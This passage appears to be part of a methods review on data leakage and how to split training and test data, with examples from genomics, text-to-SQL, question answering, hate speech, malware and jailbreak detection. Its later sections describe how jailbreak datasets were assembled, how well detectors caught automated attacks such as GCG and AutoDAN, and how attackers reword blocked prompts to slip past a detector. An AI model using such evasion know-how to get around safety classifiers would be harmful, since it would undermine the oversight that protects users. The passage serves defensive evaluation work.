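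The same check would work for a classifier that detects harmful responses. Suppose it trains on five models' answers to a set of prompts and is tested on a sixth model's answers to the same prompts. The baseline score for each test answer is the share of the five training answers to that prompt that were harmful. A classifier that can't beat this baseline may have learned only which prompts tend to draw harmful answers. That might still be useful if the same prompts appear in deployment, but a lookup table could give the same result.

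### Relatives on other chromosomes

Researchers who work with DNA often hold out whole chromosomes. This keeps neighbouring stretches of DNA, which tend to be active together, on the same side of the split. Homologs can still end up on opposite sides, because a copied gene may be on a different chromosome from the original.

Some researchers therefore hold out whole chromosomes and also filter the test genes by their similarity to training genes. *OpenSpliceAI provides an efficient modular implementation of SpliceAI enabling easy retraining* (2025) describes a program that predicts where cells cut and rejoin the copies they make of genes. Its human test set uses chromosomes 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, but its developers also remove test genes that resemble training genes. *Deep learning the cis-regulatory code for gene expression in selected model plants* (2024) applies a similar rule to genes on the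 held-out chromosome.

*Detecting and avoiding homology-based data leakage in genome-trained sequence models* (2025) shows why this is necessary. The performance of models that predict human gene activity varied with how closely the test sequences resembled the training data. The researchers point out that even a completely overfitted model that has learned nothing about how cells regulate genes can predict the activity of sequences similar to those it has memorised.

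Their tool, hashFrag, first uses a fast search program to find pairs of sequences that might be related. It then scores how well each pair aligns and treats pairs above a threshold as homologs, which it keeps on the same side of the split. The researchers set the threshold at 60 after scoring shuffled sequences, which resemble each other only by chance. A developer clustering prompts could similarly set a threshold by measuring how similar unrelated prompts usually look. Splitting with hashFrag sometimes also produced better models, perhaps because a validation set without homologs of the training sequences is a better guide to when to stop training.

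Chromosome splits can still be useful when researchers also change what counts as an example. Whalen and colleagues describe their earlier work on predicting contacts between promoters, where a cell starts reading a gene, and enhancers, which help to switch the gene on. Some promoters were hubs that contacted many enhancers, and shuffling the measurements left the model's score unchanged. The researchers then replaced the enhancer–promoter pairs with pairs of DNA windows, which greatly reduced the hubs, and held out whole chromosomes. The new model generalised, and it relied on much the same features under random and grouped evaluation, so an inflated score does not prove that a model has learned nothing useful.

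### When relatives reveal little

Keeping similar sequences on the same side of the split does not always lower scores. *mRNABench* (2025) compares three biologically informed splits with random ones on tasks involving messenger RNA, the copies of genes from which cells make proteins, and none of the three lowered scores consistently. Scores for predicting where proteins bind to the RNA fell more with a split based on short runs of letters, which makes sense because the binding sites are only about four to seven letters long. Scores for predicting a gene's function fell more with a split that kept homologs together. The useful definition of similarity therefore depends on what determines the label.

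*Training PBertKla on an Integrated Multi-Source Dataset with a Machine-Learning Layer* (2026) found only small differences between a random split and three grouped splits. The model uses a short window of sequence around each lysine, a kind of amino acid, to predict whether it carries a particular chemical modification. Its AUROC was 0.913 under the random split, 0.897 when the researchers kept whole proteins together, 0.906 when they kept clusters of similar windows together, and 0.903 on average when they held out each of seven source studies in turn.

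Recognising a protein may not help the model much here, because the same protein can contain both modified and unmodified lysines. The researchers conclude that the model generalises, and the results support this for each kind of overlap separately. But each split was designed to remove only one kind. For instance, proteins from a held-out study may still appear in the training data. A split that removed all three kinds at once could lower the score further.

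### Splitting by minimising similarity

DataSAIL is a program that treats splitting as an optimisation problem. In *Data splitting to avoid information leakage with DataSAIL* (2025), Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina define the leakage of a split π as

L(π) = Σ [π(x) ≠ π(x′)] · sim(x, x′) · κ(x) · κ(x′).

The sum runs over all pairs of items. The bracket is 1 if the split puts x and x′ in different parts and 0 otherwise, so only similarity between parts counts. The function sim measures how alike two items are, and κ is the number of examples in an item, which is more than 1 if the item is a cluster.

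In a hypothetical set of four prompts, A, A′, B and B′, the pairs A and A′ and B and B′ each have a similarity of 0.9, and every other pair has a similarity of 0.1. Putting A and A′ in training and the other two in the test set separates four dissimilar pairs, so L is 0.4. Putting A and B in training instead separates both similar pairs and two dissimilar ones, so L is 2.0.

DataSAIL looks for the split with the lowest L that keeps each part close to its requested size. Joeres and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. The program therefore groups the data into clusters and uses a standard solver to assign them to the parts. On one chemistry dataset, about 50 clusters were enough for good results, and using more than 150 brought no improvement.

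The user can also require each part to contain the same mix of labels. This matters when similar examples tend to share a label. If harmful prompts mostly resemble other harmful prompts, the split with the least leakage might put nearly all of them in one part.

For paired data, such as drugs and the proteins they bind, DataSAIL can split both sides at once. It discards a pair if the drug goes to the training set and the protein to the test set. On a large set of drug–protein pairs, all the models did worse under this two-sided split than under any other. The researchers warn that such a score is too pessimistic if the model will face data similar to its training data.

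### How much leakage remains?

In their 2026 *Addendum*, Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina used a scaled version of L to compare DataSAIL's splits with splits that other researchers had built for particular datasets. On Bernett and colleagues' gold-standard dataset, the existing split scored 0.3642 and DataSAIL's scored 0.0465, about an eighth as much.

This comparison partly favours DataSAIL, which minimises the same measure of similarity used to compare the splits, while Bernett and colleagues minimised a different one. The addendum compares only leakage, not the accuracy of models, so it doesn't show that the old split inflated any score. Any remaining similarity helped the models that Bernett and colleagues tested very little, since none exceeded 56%. It could have helped the later model that reached 63.1%, and retraining that model on DataSAIL's split would be a good way to find out.

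The scaled score also depends on the sizes of the parts. A random split into 80%, 10% and 10% puts 34% of all pairs in different parts, and such splits scored about 0.33 on most of the chemistry datasets in the addendum. So a score of 0.36 can mean different things for splits with different proportions. DataSAIL kept the gold-standard dataset's proportions, so that comparison is fair in this respect.

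DataSAIL does not always improve on the split made by a dataset's developers. On PINDER, another collection of interacting proteins, the developers' split scored 0.0068 and DataSAIL's scored 0.0140 (lower is better). On a drug–protein dataset whose developers had capped the similarity between parts, DataSAIL lowered the score only from 0.4484 to 0.4277.

Capping similarity and minimizing its total, L, protect against different problems. L hardly changes when one test item has a near-copy in training, and neither does the average similarity that Reimer and colleagues used for molecules. An older measure averages each test item's similarity to its nearest training item. Joeres and colleagues consider this incomplete because it counts only the largest leak for each test item and ignores the validation set. But the largest leak matters most for a model that copies from the nearest relative. A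 developer can use DataSAIL to make the split and then check for near-copies separately.

### Correcting the metric instead of the split

Even careful collection would leave some bias in protein data, because some proteins, called hubs, really do have many partners. Whalen and colleagues warn that deleting hubs or thinning out their interactions can make a dataset biologically unrealistic. In *Towards a more accurate and reliable evaluation of machine learning protein–protein interaction* (2025), Nogueira-Rodríguez, Glez-Peña and colleagues treat such biases as unavoidable and propose changing the metric.

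Their metric scores each protein's predictions separately, using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions. A model that answers "yes" to every pair containing a certain protein may often be right, but it shows no ability to tell that protein's partners from its non-partners.

The researchers tested this on about 11,200 pairs of yeast proteins. Under a random split, the per-protein score was about as low as the ordinary MCC on unseen proteins. On unseen proteins, the per-protein score was lower still. They chose the number of folds so that both splits trained on similar numbers of pairs, so a smaller training set is unlikely to explain the drop.

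With this metric, a researcher who studies familiar proteins can keep a random split without giving the model full credit for the hub shortcut. The metric probably doesn't remove the shortcut entirely, because a protein's possible partners also differ in how often they interact, and a model that recognises the partners can still score above zero.

For a reward model, the equivalent is to evaluate each pair of generators separately. With the MCC as the score, a reward model that only detects a generator's style gets no credit, however often that generator wins.

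## Language tasks: splitting by query template, answer and author

Many databases accept requests only in SQL, a formal language. A text-to-SQL system translates an ordinary question, such as "Who teaches MATH 456 next semester?", into a SQL query that retrieves the answer. Different questions often need the same query with different names in it. For example, "Who's the professor for next semester's CHEM 789?" is worded differently but needs the same query with the course changed. A text-to-SQL dataset is therefore much like a set of prompts made from templates.

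### Old queries with new names

*Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology* (Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues, 2018) compared two ways of splitting text-to-SQL data. The usual question split treats each question as a separate item, so the same query can occur in both the training and test sets with different names. For the query split, the researchers replaced the names and numbers in every query with variables. They treated queries that became identical as one template and kept all of that template's questions on the same side of the split.

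They also built a baseline that cannot write a new query. It picks a template from the training data and chooses words from the question to fill the slots, so its accuracy under the query split is zero by design. The table compares it with one of their neural networks, which writes a query piece by piece and can copy names from the question:

| Dataset | Questions per template | Baseline, question split | Network, question split | Network, query split |
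|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advising (university courses) | 21.7 | 80% | 70% | 0% |
| Restaurants | 16.4 | 95% | 100% | 4% |
| ATIS (flights) | 5.6 | 46% | 51% | 32% |
| Scholar (publications) | 4.2 | 52% | 59% | 5% |
| GeoQuery (US geography) | 3.6 | 57% | 71% | 20% |
| IMDB (films) | 1.5 | 0% | 26% | 9% |
| Yelp (businesses) | 1.2 | 1% | 12% | 4% |
| Academic (publications) | 1.1 | 0% | 81% | 74% |

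A developer who saw only the question split would have picked the baseline for Advising. The network had apparently learned much the same strategy as the baseline, since under the query split 675 of its 705 outputs on Advising matched some other query in the dataset except for the names. Those 705 questions probably come from only about 30 templates, so the network's score of zero is less precise than it looks, but none of the other four networks exceeded 2%.

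On Academic the gap is small because nearly every question has its own template, which makes the two splits almost the same. The lack of repeated templates doesn't explain the high score under the query split, since IMDB and Yelp also have few repeats and the network did badly on both. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues suspect that Academic's questions are simpler. All of them begin with "return me", followed by the desired field and sometimes a few conditions.

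The researchers still consider the question split a correct test of whether a system copes with new wording, if the dataset covers everything users will ask. *Are LLMs Overkill for Databases?* (2026) gives some support for this view. Across more than 20,000 queries for 376 database designs, the most common 13% of templates accounted for 90% of queries.

GeoQuery shows how much this could matter. A perfect slot-filler would score 78% on its question split, so about 22% of the test questions need a template missing from training. If the network got 20% of those right, as it did under the query split, it must have got about 85% of the others right. If 90% of users' questions needed a template seen in training, its accuracy would be about 79%, higher than under either split. The 90% is uncertain because the 2026 study generated its questions from the database designs, and real users may ask more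 unusual questions.

Researchers also disagree about which queries count as the same. *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems* (2025) masks table and column names as well as values, so queries with the same structure fall into one group even if they use different tables. *Recent Advances in Text-to-SQL* (2022) describes a split by database, which tests a system on databases absent from training. A narrower definition can make grouping nearly useless. For example, GeoQuery queries can also be written in a formal notation other than SQL, which represents "what state has the largest capital" and "which state's capital city is the largest" differently, although both have the same SQL. When Finegan-Dollak and colleagues grouped queries by that notation, the choice of split had little effect.

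The 2018 networks learned SQL from a few thousand examples at most. Current language models were pretrained on plenty of it, so their gaps are probably smaller. High scores on old splits are still hard to interpret, though. *LLMSQL* (2025) cleaned up WikiSQL, a large dataset of questions about Wikipedia tables, and kept its original split as far as possible. Several small models, including one with a billion parameters, exceeded 90% accuracy after fine-tuning. In the original WikiSQL, one query pattern accounts for more than half of the data, so a model can score well there without combining familiar parts into new queries.

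### Repeated questions and answers

Researchers can measure overlap without making a new split. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, sorted the test questions of three factual question-answering datasets by what they shared with the training data. All three datasets had random splits with no exact duplicates, but 58% to 72% of test answers were also training answers. They checked 1,000 test questions per dataset by hand and found that 28% to 34% were paraphrases of a training question. For example, one test set contained "who played pink in pink floyd the wall", and its training set contained "who played pink in the movie the wall".

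The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers on Natural Questions, a dataset of questions that people typed into a search engine:

| System | All questions | Repeated question | New question, familiar answer | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD (reads 100 retrieved documents) | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| T5-11B (answers from memory) | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART (answers from memory) | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
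| Nearest neighbour | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

The nearest-neighbour system finds the most similar training question and returns its answer. It did as well as BART overall, which suggests that BART had learned to do little more than recall training answers. Sorting the test set this way requires no retraining, so the amount and variety of training data stay the same.

However, the groups differ in difficulty. Lewis and colleagues expect common answers, such as countries and famous people, to be rarer among the new answers. FiD can look answers up, yet its accuracy halved between the second and fourth columns, so part of the drop probably reflects harder questions. People also repeat each other's questions on search engines, so the overall score may be a fair forecast of performance there. The last column is a better guide to how a system handles something new.

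A similar overlap can affect probes that detect hallucinations, which are false statements a language model presents as fact. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) tested these probes on a dataset with several questions about each scientist. When all the questions about a scientist were on the same side of the split, one method had an AUROC of 0.908 on a Llama model, compared with 0.917 under a random split. A second method's score rose more under the random split, but that score also came from a single test set instead of cross-validation, so having the same scientists in the training and test data may not explain the whole increase.

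### Writers and raters

Crowd workers write many language datasets, and a few prolific workers often write most of the examples. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019), Geva, Goldberg and Berant tested whether BERT, an early pretrained language model, could handle examples by writers whose work it hadn't trained on. They held out the examples of five less prolific writers at a time and compared BERT's accuracy on them with its accuracy on a random split of the same size.

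On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions written by 84 people, accuracy was lower in all five trials, by 12 to 23 points. On CommonsenseQA, the differences ranged from a loss of 9.5 points to a gain of 6.5, but these results are very noisy because some test sets had only about 45 questions. On MNLI, a much larger set of sentence pairs, the differences ranged from a loss of 4.6 points to a gain of 2.5.

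Holding out the most prolific writers one at a time lowered accuracy in only about half of the cases. Some people write easier questions than others, which can hide the effect of an unfamiliar style. Geva and colleagues therefore moved 10% to 30% of the held-out writer's examples into the training set and removed the same number of other examples. If a writer's questions were just hard, this should have made little difference. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points for each of the five most prolific writers. On MNLI it hardly changed, so the differences there were mostly due to difficulty.

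Scores also rose for writers whose questions had scored above the random split when held out. A split gap of zero or less therefore doesn't prove that a model ignores who wrote an example, because easy questions can offset the loss from holding out their writer. Safety researchers could run the same test by moving a few examples from a held-out template or source into training, much as Akhi did with 24 prompts of unfamiliar attack types.

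Other annotators only rate texts, and researchers now fine-tune large language models to predict how a particular person will rate them. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) used one split with new texts and possibly familiar raters, and another with new raters and possibly familiar texts. Removing both overlaps at once can mean discarding much of the data, as it would have in *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025), because so many people had commented on so many posts.

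*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a competition in which every rater in the test data also appeared in training, which the organisers list as a limitation. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports separate scores for raters seen in training and for unseen raters. The score on unseen raters is the relevant one for a reward model that must serve new users.

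### Hate speech from a handful of accounts

Hate-speech detectors are similar to refusal classifiers, since both look for harmful text. In *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019) re-examined two leading systems and the Twitter dataset their scores were based on. One account had written 44% of the sexist tweets and another had written 96% of the racist ones. They calculated that a classifier that only recognised these two accounts would have a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each class) of 87%.

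They first found two ordinary leaks. The first system had learned its word representations from the whole dataset, including the test labels. The developers of the second had made extra copies of hateful tweets before splitting the data, which put copies of some tweets on both sides. The researchers fixed these leaks, then held out whole authors, and also tested the systems on a separate dataset called SemEval:

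| Evaluation | First system, macro F1 | Second system, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original method | 93.1 | 94.5 |
| Random split without the leaks | 73.1 | 79.6 |
| Unfamiliar authors | 43.9 | 34.9 |
| SemEval | 47.5 | 47.2 |

Differences other than authorship explain part of the drop between the second and third rows. The first two rows use three classes (sexist, racist and neither), while the last two use only hateful and not hateful. The published precision and recall also imply that just over half of the tweets by unfamiliar authors were hateful, compared with about a third of the whole dataset, and F1 depends on this proportion.

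Detection rates are easier to compare. The second system correctly labelled 77% of sexist tweets and 81% of racist ones under the corrected random split, but when tested on unfamiliar authors it caught only 3.5% of hateful tweets. The first system caught 48% of sexist tweets and 64% of racist ones under the random split, and 15% of hateful tweets by unfamiliar authors.

The two prolific accounts always stayed in the training set, because Arango and colleagues required it to contain at least 85% of each class. The systems therefore learned about racism almost entirely from one person's tweets. Their low scores may greatly understate what they could learn from a better dataset. Still, the author split gave scores much closer to the SemEval result than the random split did.

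The researchers then tried to improve the training data by capping the number of tweets per account and adding 1,430 hateful tweets from another dataset. Macro F1 rose to 78.4 and 75.8 on unfamiliar authors but reached only 51.6 and 54.1 on SemEval, so the author split now overestimated performance on SemEval by more than 20 points. A likely reason is that the new source supplied about half of the hateful tweets and none of the harmless ones, so the models could use its style to predict the label even when the author was unfamiliar. Fomin's pool of prompt-attack datasets had the same flaw.

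Even the small gain on SemEval is doubtful for the first system, whose balanced accuracy fell from 54.2% to 53.4% because it now flagged far more harmless tweets as well as more hateful ones. The second system's balanced accuracy rose from 53.3% to 59.9%.

Shared authors may cause the same problem in other tasks. *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* (2026) cites earlier research showing that splitting by post, which lets the same user appear in both the training and test data, can inflate scores by 5 to 10 points in authorship tasks. It warns that models meant to detect mental-health conditions may also learn to recognise users.

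Evaluators often cannot check whether examples share an author because the author labels are missing. When Arango and colleagues asked the SemEval organisers which tweets shared an author, the organisers declined, partly on privacy grounds. *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation* (2023) splits hate-speech data by a model's internal representations, which requires no author or source labels. Where author labels exist, *Introducing the Privacy-HSD Trade-off* (2026) trains a second classifier to identify the author from a hate-speech model's representations. This can show that the representations contain information about authors, but not that the model uses it to detect hate speech.

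### Standard splits or random ones?

For decades, language researchers have often compared systems on one fixed "standard" split. Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We need to talk about standard splits*, questioned this practice using part-of-speech taggers, programs that label each word as a noun, verb and so on. They reran six taggers on the standard split of a collection of *Wall Street Journal* articles and reproduced the published ranking. They then repeated the comparison on 20 random splits.

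Most of the ranking stayed the same, except for the Stanford tagger's lead over another tagger, LAPOS. On the standard split, Stanford had scored 97.35% to LAPOS's 97.22%, a statistically significant difference. It was significantly better on only one of the 20 random splits, and worse on two. On a re-annotated version of the data, it was never significantly better and was worse on 14 splits. Gorman and Bedrick therefore recommend using many random splits to compare systems.

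Their random splits also gave slightly higher scores. The researchers suggest this is because they shuffled individual sentences, which put sentences from the same article in both the training and test sets. In the standard split, for instance, "asbestos" occurs 15 times in one training article and only once in the test set. Repeated random splits of this kind can show whether a ranking depends on a particular test set, but they slightly inflate every system's score. Drawing whole articles at random would avoid this and still allow repeated comparisons.

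Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, replied that random splits overestimate performance. They compared several kinds of split with new samples from similar sources, such as another newspaper or a later year. In the length split, short sentences were used for training and long ones for testing. In the adversarial split, the test set was the nearest neighbours of a randomly chosen example, which was meant to make the training and test data as different as possible.

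Most scores in the table are the share of a simple baseline's errors that the system removes, (p − b)/(1 − b), where p is the system's performance and b is the baseline's. The last row gives an error, so higher is worse:

| Task | Random | Length | Adversarial | New sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
| Probe for word content | 0.527 | 0.232 | 0.250 | 0.279 |
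| Probe for swapped words | 0.808 | 0.695 | 0.706 | 0.450 |
| Headline writing | 0.095 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.069 |
| Emoji prediction | 0.125 | 0.196 | −0.040 | 0.091 |
| News classification | 0.681 | 0.720 | 0.634 | 0.618 |
| Translation quality (error) | 0.626 | 0.621 | 0.711 | 0.767 |

The random split was too optimistic on all seven tasks, while the adversarial split was too optimistic on four and too pessimistic on three. Søgaard and colleagues report a mean squared difference from results on the new samples of 0.030 for random splits and 0.011 for adversarial ones. They recommend collecting several independent test sets or, if that isn't possible, using several biased splits.

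The case for adversarial splits is weaker than those averages suggest. Nearly 90% of the random splits' squared difference comes from the two probing tasks, where the new samples came from a different collection of books. On the other five tasks, the mean squared difference is about 0.005 for random splits, 0.004 for adversarial splits and 0.009 for length splits. The length split even gave higher scores than the random split on emoji prediction and news classification.

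Random splits could still mislead a developer choosing between models. Removing the final layer of the part-of-speech tagger lowered its score from 0.962 to 0.952 under random splits, but raised it from 0.927 to 0.930 on the new sample. The two papers are compatible, since Gorman and Bedrick show that one fixed test set can produce an unstable ranking, and Søgaard and colleagues show that even a stable ranking may not hold on new data.

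### Objections to deliberately hard splits

A split can separate the data almost perfectly without making the task harder. *Splytters* (Larson and Shah, 2026) describes a software library with 31 ways to split a dataset and tests eight adversarial ones on text classification. On film reviews, one method produced training and test sets that a classifier could tell apart with an AUC of 0.995, yet accuracy on the reviews didn't fall. The two sets differed mainly in sentence length, which matters little for judging whether a review is positive.

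Another adversarial method lowered accuracy on the same reviews by 29.1 points. An evaluator can therefore make a model look fragile or robust by choosing the split. Larson and Shah advise reporting the random-split score beside any other, along with the method and settings. The settings matter because changing the number of clusters in one method from 5 to 200 changed its effect by a median of 15.9 points across 12 text, image and audio datasets.

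With that method, a hard split can also create the weakness it measures. The method groups similar examples into clusters and starts the test set with those whose label is unusual for their cluster. Clusters therefore predict labels better in the training set than in the full dataset. A low score shows that such training data can mislead the model, but a developer who trains on the full dataset may never have that problem. Adversarial methods also tend to put outliers in the test set, and which examples count as outliers depends on the program that measures similarity.

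*What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) objects to the related practice of building tests from examples that existing models get wrong. It accepts the complaints about ordinary benchmarks but argues that researchers should fix the faults directly, for instance by checking test examples more carefully. It argues that they can do this while drawing training and test data from the same distribution. This would deal with wrong labels and ambiguous questions, but it wouldn't help much if future users differ from the people who supplied the data.

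Sampling from actual use avoids having to decide how hard a split should be. *HateDay* (2024) did this for hate speech with a dataset representing one day on Twitter. Detectors performed very poorly on it, especially in non-European languages. Perspective API, a moderation tool its developers had optimised for real-world use, often beat the academic classifiers that had outperformed it on traditional datasets.

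## Jailbreak detectors over time: training on the past, testing on the future

A jailbreak detector deployed today will face both old and new attacks, because some people reuse working jailbreaks for months while others invent new ones. A temporal split trains on examples from before a chosen date and tests on later ones, so the test set keeps the mixture of old and new attacks that arrived after that date.

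This is probably why date splits gave the best forecasts in Sheridan's study of drug-discovery models. A date split also captures changes in harmless traffic, which can cause new false alarms.

### Three rules from malware detection

Researchers who detect malicious software met this problem earlier. Malware comes in families of close relatives, much like prompts from one template, and new families keep appearing. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, tested published classifiers on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. They compared ten-fold cross-validation, which mixes apps from all three years, with training on 2014 and testing on the next two years. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison in an extended version of *TESSERACT*, with 259,230 apps and four years of test data:

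| Classifier | Study | F1, cross-validation | F1, trained on 2014 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | Pendlebury and colleagues | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| MaMaDroid | Pendlebury and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| Drebin | Kan and colleagues | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| DeepDrebin | Kan and colleagues | 0.84 | 0.36 |

Part of each drop comes from training on less data, since one year has far fewer apps than nine tenths of the whole collection. Retraining recovered much of the loss. When Pendlebury and colleagues retrained Drebin every month on all earlier apps with correct labels, its average F1 rose from 0.58 to 0.82. That took 71,988 new labels, but 709 well-chosen ones raised its average F1 to 0.71.

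Pendlebury and colleagues set three rules for such tests. Every training example must be older than every test example. Harmless and malicious test examples must come from the same period, or a classifier can separate them by, for instance, the Android version they were written for. Finally, the share of malware in the test set must match its share in real use.

The third rule matters because F1 depends on the share of malicious apps. When 90% of both the training and the test apps were malicious, Drebin had an F1 of 0.94 and MaMaDroid 0.96, even with the correct time order. A classifier that flags every app would score 0.95 on such a test set.

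Breaking the second rule, by drawing harmless and malicious apps from different periods, can inflate a score or lower it. Drebin's F1 rose from 0.58 to 0.77 in the first study but fell from 0.47 to 0.30 in the second.

### Ten months of jailbreaks

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of 19,650 harmless prompts and 3,900 jailbreaks dated between February and December 2023. The harmless prompts are real messages from WildChat, a public log of chatbot conversations, but most of the jailbreaks are simulations that come from JailbreakChat, a website where users posted and voted on jailbreak templates.

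Piet and colleagues recovered the vote counts from archived copies of the site and drew ten jailbreaks for each day from a pool of 76 templates. About half the draws favoured the templates with the most votes, to imitate novices, and the rest favoured those gaining votes fastest, to imitate experienced users. The researchers paired each draw with a different harmful request to produce 3,000 jailbreaks, and added about 900 more from forums and prompt-sharing sites after checking them manually.

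They fine-tuned a language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to detect the jailbreaks. One version trained only on the first month, while the others retrained every week and faced the next week's prompts. The table gives the share of jailbreaks that each version missed at two false-alarm rates:

| Training | Missed at 1% false alarms | Missed at 0.1% false alarms | Missed in the last month, at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
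| First month only | 2.0% | 4.2% | 5.5% |
| Weekly, with correct labels | 0.2% | 0.3% | – |
| Weekly, with the detector's own labels | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The lower false-alarm rate is more useful because jailbreaks are rare in ordinary traffic. Piet and colleagues found 54 in the WildChat data, or about 27 in every 10,000 messages, although they checked by hand only the messages that had produced a toxic response. In every 10,000 messages, a detector would wrongly flag about 100 at a false-alarm rate of 1% and about 10 at 0.1%.

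The method in the third row of the table needs no human labels after the first month. Each week the current detector labels the new prompts, and the next version trains on those labels as if they were correct. This works only if the detector already recognises most new jailbreaks when they arrive. A miss rate of 0.3% over the nine test months means the detector missed about ten jailbreaks, so the new templates must have closely resembled the old ones.

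Self-labelling did much worse when the detector started with only one week of labelled data. With monthly retraining on its own labels, it caught 95.6% of jailbreaks at a false-alarm rate of 0.3%. It caught 95.5% without any retraining and 99.8% when retrained on correct labels.

The evidence that the fixed detector got steadily worse is weaker than the evidence that retraining helps. The fixed detector's average detection rate at 0.1% false alarms has a margin of error of two points over ten runs, and the last-month figure comes from a single run. That month contains only about 300 simulated jailbreaks, so one or two popular templates could account for the 5.5% miss rate.

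Piet and colleagues don't report results for a random split, but detection could have been at most 4.2 points higher than on their temporal split, since no detector catches more than 100% of jailbreaks. That gap is much smaller than the loss of nearly 60 points when David and colleagues left out whole datasets. One reason it is small is that many later jailbreaks reuse templates from the first month.

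Another, less reassuring reason is that nearly all the jailbreaks come from JailbreakChat and the forum collection, while all the harmless prompts come from WildChat, so a prompt's source predicts its label in every month. Splitting the data by date can't expose this shortcut, because the sources are the same on both sides of the cut-off.

### A recent date and a new attack

A recent jailbreak attempt can use an old template. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in malware, which security companies said still circulates years after it first appears. It is right to include such examples in a temporal split, but the overall score may then be a poor measure of performance on new attacks. Reporting the detection rate separately for templates that first appeared after the cut-off would help.

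Piet and colleagues came close to this by testing their detector on GCG and AutoDAN, two methods that generate attack text automatically and don't appear in their dataset. The detector caught 12% of the GCG prompts and 9% of the AutoDAN prompts. If GCG prompts made up a tenth of all jailbreaks, its detection rate would fall from 99.7% to about 91%. Akhi's classifier failed similarly on obfuscated attacks withheld from its training data.

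Piet and colleagues excluded automated attacks because they considered them rare and costly to run. That may have been true in 2023, but the exclusion means that the mix of attacks in the test depended on their judgement as well as on when the attacks appeared.

A jailbreak's date can be ambiguous. Piet and colleagues treat each JailbreakChat template as new on the day its votes peaked, although people may have used it earlier. They removed 18 forum jailbreaks that matched a template but predated its peak. Their check compared only the first 150 characters, so an early copy with a different opening could have remained in the training data.

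Malware researchers can date an app in several ways, such as by when a developer built it or when a market published it. Chow and colleagues recommend the publication date for modelling what a market contains, because an old malicious app that reappears should count as current traffic. The build date is more relevant to how malware evolves, but attackers can easily change it.

### The choice of cut-off

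An estimate from a single cut-off may be unusually high or low. Chow and colleagues call this "temporal luck". They also compared two Android datasets that cover the same years and follow all three of Pendlebury and colleagues' rules. Five classifiers consistently scored higher on one dataset than on the other.

The two *TESSERACT* studies differ on which classifier performs better over time. In the first, a deep-learning classifier that uses Drebin's features averaged an F1 of 0.64 over two years, compared with 0.58 for Drebin. In the second, the same type of classifier, by then called DeepDrebin, scored 0.36 over four years, compared with 0.47 for Drebin. Both studies trained on apps from 2014, but the sample of apps, the number of features and the length of the test all changed, so any of these could explain the reversal.

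To summarise a classifier's performance over time, Pendlebury and colleagues calculate the area under its monthly scores. For scores f₁ to f_N, this is

AUT = (1 / (N − 1)) · Σ (fₖ + fₖ₊₁) / 2,

where the sum runs from k = 1 to N − 1. A classifier that scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 in three successive months has an AUT of 0.6, and so does one that scores 0.6 every month. The first is better for a developer who retrains monthly and the second for one who rarely retrains, so the monthly scores are worth publishing too. Repeating the test with several cut-offs would also show how much the result depends on the starting date.

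### Attackers respond to the detector

Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't know about the detector or don't try to evade it. The jailbreaks of 2023 evolved partly in response to the safety training of chatbots at the time, but nobody wrote them to evade this detector. Once a detector is in use, attackers can reword a blocked prompt until it passes. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes new attack methods as a continuing problem after deployment.

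No split of existing data can measure how people will respond to a detector that didn't exist when the data was collected. The score from a temporal split is therefore probably too optimistic for a detector that attackers can probe repeatedly, and the error may grow with time. Testing the finished detector against human or automated attempts to evade it can provide some of the missing evidence.

A developer can also watch for signs that the old test no longer applies. Qian and colleagues compare the language model's activations on recent attack prompts with those from each known attack method, and raise an alarm when none of the known methods fits. The two versions of this alarm detected 45.8% and 64.8% of unseen sources, so it would still miss many new attacks.

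### What the language model has already read

A detector built on a language model depends on both the model's pretraining data and the data used to train the detector, and a temporal split usually applies only to the second. Piet and colleagues built their detector on Llama-3.2-3B, which has a stated knowledge cut-off of December 2023, the month their dataset ends. The model's pretraining data may include the JailbreakChat templates, along with discussions that call them jailbreaks. If so, when the detector was trained on the first month, its base model had already been trained on some of the later attacks, and a detector actually built in early 2023 might have missed more than 4.2%.

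Only prompts created after the cut-off avoid this problem, and a reworded copy of an older prompt doesn't count as new. The stated cut-off may also be wrong. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) cites earlier research that found differences between models' stated and effective cut-offs. Leaving several months between the cut-off and the first test prompt would give some protection.

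Researchers often look for contamination by comparing a model's accuracy on questions from before and after its cut-off, and read a drop as a sign that the model had memorised the older questions. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) found that the drop depends on how the questions are written. They had a language model write 1,643 multi-step questions based on mathematics and physics papers from a 26-month period. Across eight models, accuracy was on average 2.2 points higher after the cut-off than before it.

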